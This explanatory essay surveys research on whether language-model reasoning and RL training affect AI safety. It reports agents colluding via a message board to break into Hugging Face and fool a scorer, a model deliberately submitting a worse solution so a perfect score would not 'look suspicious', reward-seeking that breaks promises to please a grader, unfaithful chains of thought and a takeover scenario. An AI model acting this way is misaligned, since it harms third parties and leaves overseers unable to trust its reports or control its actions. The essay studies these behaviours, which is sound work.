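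The case for reasoning is strongest for harms on a much larger scale, though even there robot bodies may eventually matter. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a group of AI agents first gains control of the company that runs it, then of the development of later systems. It acquires physical power only because governments and militaries have come to depend on those systems. People and existing machines would do the physical work. But to manage without people, an AI system would need machines that could repair power stations and make computer chips. Progress in robotics could therefore determine how long AI systems need human cooperation.

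### Reasoning or motive at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, using about 1,300 transcripts. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

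The agents reasoned well in many respects. Within four hours they had a method for working out the flag for any task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. From a paper about the test, they concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. This led them to divide up the work of fooling it, and hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, most to learn more about how the scorer worked. Their inference was plausible, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

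Better reasoning might have corrected that belief, but it would not have removed the willingness to cheat. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which Cotra had not expected. Wanting a high score on their own tasks does not fully explain why they took this risk, so the agents also seem to have had some disposition to cooperate.

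Evidence also suggests that motive can change while ability stays much the same. OpenAI said that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT (Defense One, 2026). The company presumably chose a favourable comparison, and even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. If it had applied equally to all 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and only one agent had started the main message board. Still, such a large drop would be hard to explain if reasoning ability alone determined what the agents did.

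Reasoning does explain much of the difference from earlier incidents. Cotra notes that six months earlier, a typical cheating agent worked alone and edited a test or opened a file of answers. Those agents were also trying to get a passing score, but they did not run multi-day research projects. Cotra describes the change as a jump in propensities, including cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Some of these are partly abilities, since an agent can hardly pursue an ambitious plan it cannot work out.

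The message board is also relevant to Byrnes's view, because it let the group accumulate knowledge although no model's weights changed. When agents reached the end of their runs, others continued from what they had written. This shows that agents without continual learning can sustain a harmful project for longer than any one of them runs. They did so for only a few days, on a kind of work the models already knew, so the case doesn't show that notes can replace continual learning in general.

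The agents therefore attacked because of their motives, and how far they got depended on their reasoning. Vision and control of a body apparently played no part. Wijk and colleagues could distinguish the agents' motives in such detail largely because the agents had written out their reasoning in words people can read.

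## Does it matter for safety that the reasoning was learned from human text?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned in words because their developers had started from a network that predicts human writing. Some people think this origin makes language models safer than other kinds of AI, and that reinforcement learning (RL) is eroding this advantage. The post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* made this case in late 2024, three months after OpenAI described o1, an early model trained with RL to reason at length.

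The post contrasts "pure language modeling" with open-ended RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems:

| | Trained to predict human text | Trained with open-ended RL |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak pressure to surpass the people it imitates | Rewards for solving problems, with no human ceiling |
| Planning | Only has to produce a good next token | Rewards for planning ahead, which can make strategic lies useful |
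| Written reasoning | Imitates reasoning that people can read | Rewards depend on the result, so the steps may stop reflecting how the model reached it |

The writer worries about using RL to make the underlying network more capable, but accepts using it to train a chatbot on people's judgements if this makes the model more helpful without making it much more capable. The writer also accepts running a plain language model many times, with chains of thought and tools.

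Each row of the table needs qualifying. Yudkowsky's example of the primes shows that training on prediction can reward superhuman ability, although the reward is small. Claude chose its rhymes before writing the line, so a model that writes one token at a time can still plan. Many base models already imitate solutions written by RL-trained models. Vintage models are among the few that come close to what the post describes, but they are far too weak to be useful assistants.

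### Is it better to reason in the open?

One commenter on the post replied that chains of thought make alignment easier because they get more ability out of the same network, so less of the computation is hidden. Between two equally capable systems, the commenter would prefer a weaker network that RL had taught to write out its reasoning over a stronger one that did everything internally.

The writer thought this was the wrong comparison, because the first priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of capability, however a system reaches them. The commenter agreed that adding RL to a given language model makes it riskier, but expected companies to keep making models more capable whatever anyone preferred. They therefore disagree mostly about whether developers can be persuaded to stop at a given level. Avoiding RL is a plausible way to stop if developers can be persuaded, but otherwise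 it matters more how much of the reasoning people can read.

Avoiding RL might also sacrifice less ability than the post suggests, since power sampling recovered part of the gain from RL without further training. But power sampling helped little on harder problems, so frontier models would still lose a lot of ability without RL.

Another commenter distinguished RL that rewards correct answers from RL that rewards getting things done in the world, and found the first much less worrying. The writer agreed but expected the second kind to become common soon. Companies now sell models that work as agents for hours, so the distinction is less reassuring than it was in 2024.

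### A predictor can play many characters

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a base model is better understood as a simulation in which many characters can appear than as an agent with goals of its own. If a prompt begins a conversation between a doctor and a patient, the model can continue both parts. The doctor in the text wants to cure the patient, but this doesn't mean the model does. Training on prediction also doesn't limit what the characters want, so a capable enough model can simulate someone with any goal.

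This view supports part of the argument for prediction, since a simulator has no obvious reason to deceive anyone on its own behalf. But the characters it simulates can be dangerous, because a model that predicts well will write a convincing swindler when the text calls for one. If a program connects the model's output to a bank account or a computer network, it will carry out what the swindler writes.

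*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines the dangers of a very capable predictor. Suppose researchers give such a model the title page of a brilliant paper on AI safety, dated 15 years from now, and let it write the rest. To predict the text well, the model has to estimate who wrote it, and by then the author might be an AI system.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose the model expects AI systems to write 10% of papers in that year, and expects an AI-written paper to be 50 times as likely to be this good. The probability that an AI wrote the paper is then

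(0.1 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) = 85%

These numbers are invented, but asking for more impressive work makes the model more likely to predict an AI author. The model would then imitate an AI system whose aims nobody has checked and which might put something harmful in the paper. Hubinger and colleagues suggested using prompts that make a human author more likely and asking for work only slightly beyond what people can do. They still considered careful use of predictors the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models.

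Their argument assumes that the model remains a predictor of documents. Developers now train most models to play one character, an AI assistant, so the more pressing question is how the model predicts such an assistant would behave. It learns much of this from what people have written about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models.

### What a model learns from stories about AI

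*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this writing affects behaviour. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens across pretraining and mid-training. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

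They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to itself. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set, which came from a textbook. The base models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Situations in the documents | Textbook questions |
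|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had only a slight preference. The extra stories of bad behaviour made little difference, and none on the textbook questions. The stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to situations they did not describe. Adding these stories also worked better than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because many showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

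The difference persisted after instruction tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Developers could also add the stories only in a final billion tokens of training. After instruction tuning and training on answer pairs, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the stories throughout. Adding the stories lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

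These questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which is close to the subject of janus's view. They don't measure what a model would do over many steps with real tools. Tice and colleagues also did not use RL on reasoning, the stage most likely to overwrite what the model learned from text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One was mid-trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (around 340 million tokens), another was mid-trained on the same amount of text about misbehaving AI, and the third skipped this step. All three then had the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide the effect of the documents.

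The three versions had similar general abilities. On Tice and colleagues' own questions they came out in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The differences mostly disappeared in tests further from the documents:

- In seven tests of chat behaviour, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the version with neither.
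- In tests of agents, such as programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

On one chat test, the version trained on stories about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on stories about good behaviour. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that both kinds of story may draw the model's attention to alignment, which could make it easier to learn good behaviour later. It also warns that such documents might only make models better at detecting when they are being tested.

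The result is evidence against the idea that a modest number of uplifting stories will keep a reasoning model honest. But 340 million tokens may have been too few, and both studies used fiction and articles about invented scenarios. Neither tested the broader idea that a model picks up human norms from the other text that makes up almost all of its training data. Scores on all but one of the chat tests also improved during RL, although nothing in that RL was about safety. This conflicts with the simple view that prediction makes a model safe and RL makes it dangerous.

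### What a model learns from rewards

RL can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward-hacking as taking actions that earn a high reward but are not what the designers intended. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game did this by going round in circles, though it had no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a reward and acting on the answer. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly. For example, it may avoid cheating on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

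Good behaviour of this kind is hard to tell from honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then follows the grader preference described in its documents, the model is following the grader.

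In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers used two checkpoints, or saved versions, from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The models broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
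| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

When the documents favoured finishing the task, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high early in RL and 68 times as high late in RL. In programming tests on matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, the models again sided with the grader more as RL went on. Their choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so RL had not simply made them more responsive to documents in general.

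This is good evidence that RL can make a model's behavior depend on what its grader rewards, but it doesn't describe the version of o3 that people used. The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so the documents' largest effect was to make it honest. The experiment also depends on both kinds of training, because the models learned what the grader rewarded by predicting text, and RL seems to have determined how much that affected their behavior.

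The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, but the code and results are public. Olmo's RL was probably much smaller than OpenAI's, and its training tasks were different. Either could explain why the results differed.

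A calculation shows how RL might produce reward-seeking. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training keeps only successful attempts, the odds of thinking about the grader grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After about 25 rounds, the model would think about the grader in half of its attempts. But the model is also getting better at solving the task directly, and the growth stops once the other attempts succeed just as often.

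*Physics of RL* models this race across many training tasks. Training reinforces a trick that works on one task only on that task, while thinking about the grader can help on all of them. In the model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to win, even if it starts out very rare. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't improve the other. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also helps on many tasks. Varied training should therefore favour every general skill, including the ones developers want.

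Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more formal way to measure why a trait becomes more common during RL. The researchers tested it on different RL pipelines and models. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from Geodesic, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, focuses on the starting point. If the more common habit gets more practice, RL could turn small initial differences into large ones. This possibility is one reason to keep working on pretraining despite OpenAI's weak results.

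The reward also matters. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. By contrast, OpenAI has reported that RL on scenarios rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved a range of alignment scores. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got similar results with the smaller gpt-oss model, but much weaker ones with two others. RL can therefore improve or worsen alignment, and the 2024 post is most convincing about rewards that check only whether the final answer is right.

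### Better reasoning and weaker refusals

Training on reasoning can also make a model less safe without any rewards. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models harmful requests, with their chains of thought turned on and off, and measured how often they gave a harmful answer. They also tested the models on mathematics:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking on | Harmful answers, thinking off | Mathematics, thinking on | Mathematics, thinking off |
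|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% | 42.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% | 42.1% | 41.7% |

The models tended to think about how to do what the user had asked rather than whether they should do it. In the last row, thinking nearly doubled the model's harmful answers but barely improved its mathematics, which suggests that this tendency is not simply a side effect of better reasoning.

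The researchers then fine-tuned eight models on worked solutions to school word problems. Harmful answers rose by about five percentage points on average, although the effect varied a lot between models. Training on the same problems with a copying task instead of solutions changed almost nothing, so the reasoning seems to have caused the increase.

To find out why, Yan and colleagues looked for neurons that were most active when a model refused a harmful request. Switching these neurons off increased harmful answers by 13 points. It also lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18 points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by seven. Some neurons therefore appear to support both refusals and mathematics, and training that adjusts them for mathematics can damage refusals.

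The style of the reasoning made a large difference. Harmful answers rose in all eight models when the solutions contained lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, but fell in five of the eight when solutions of similar length avoided these habits. The models were fine-tuned on written solutions, so the damage came from imitating text, which the 2024 post treats as the safer method. However, the study tested whether models obey harmful requests, and does not show that reasoning gives them harmful aims of their own.

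### When can people trust the written reasoning?

Written reasoning lets researchers see why a model did something, which its actions alone often can't show. In one case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, a model obtained the answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution. It wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone who saw only the solution would have thought the model was mediocre and honest. A program that chooses chess moves or steers a robot leaves no comparable record, so written reasoning is an advantage of learning from human text.

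But a chain of thought is text that the model produces, and it may not describe the computation that led to the answer. Claude wrote that it had carried the 1 when it had added two numbers in a different way, probably because people explain addition by carrying. Human text contains many explanations that people made up afterwards, and a model can learn to write such explanations too.

In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions to measure how often models' reasoning leaves out something that affected their answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models had been trained with RL to reason at length, but their reasoning was still incomplete.

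Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests of reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts a model did what the grader wanted without mentioning it. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. For this reason, they measured what the models did when their beliefs changed instead of relying on the models' explanations.

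A model's written steps tend to reveal more about how it reached its answer when the task is long. A model can respond to a hint or add two small numbers in a single forward pass, so its written explanation may play no part in producing the answer. A proof that takes thousands of dependent steps won't fit in one pass, so the written reasoning is much more likely to contain the steps the model used. A long plan to deceive someone would probably show up in the written reasoning, but a small bias in a short answer might not.

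RL could weaken this link by making a chain of thought drift towards jargon that only the model can follow. The commenter on the 2024 post who favoured chains of thought considered this problem tractable. One proposal is to reword the steps regularly, so that the model can rely only on their ordinary meaning. The post's writer doubted that such measures would withstand strong enough rewards.

Changes to the network could have the same effect without any change to the rewards, as GPT-6 Astra's apparent jump in unwritten reasoning suggests. A model that no longer needs to write down its intermediate results leaves people less to check, even if it learned everything it knows from human text.
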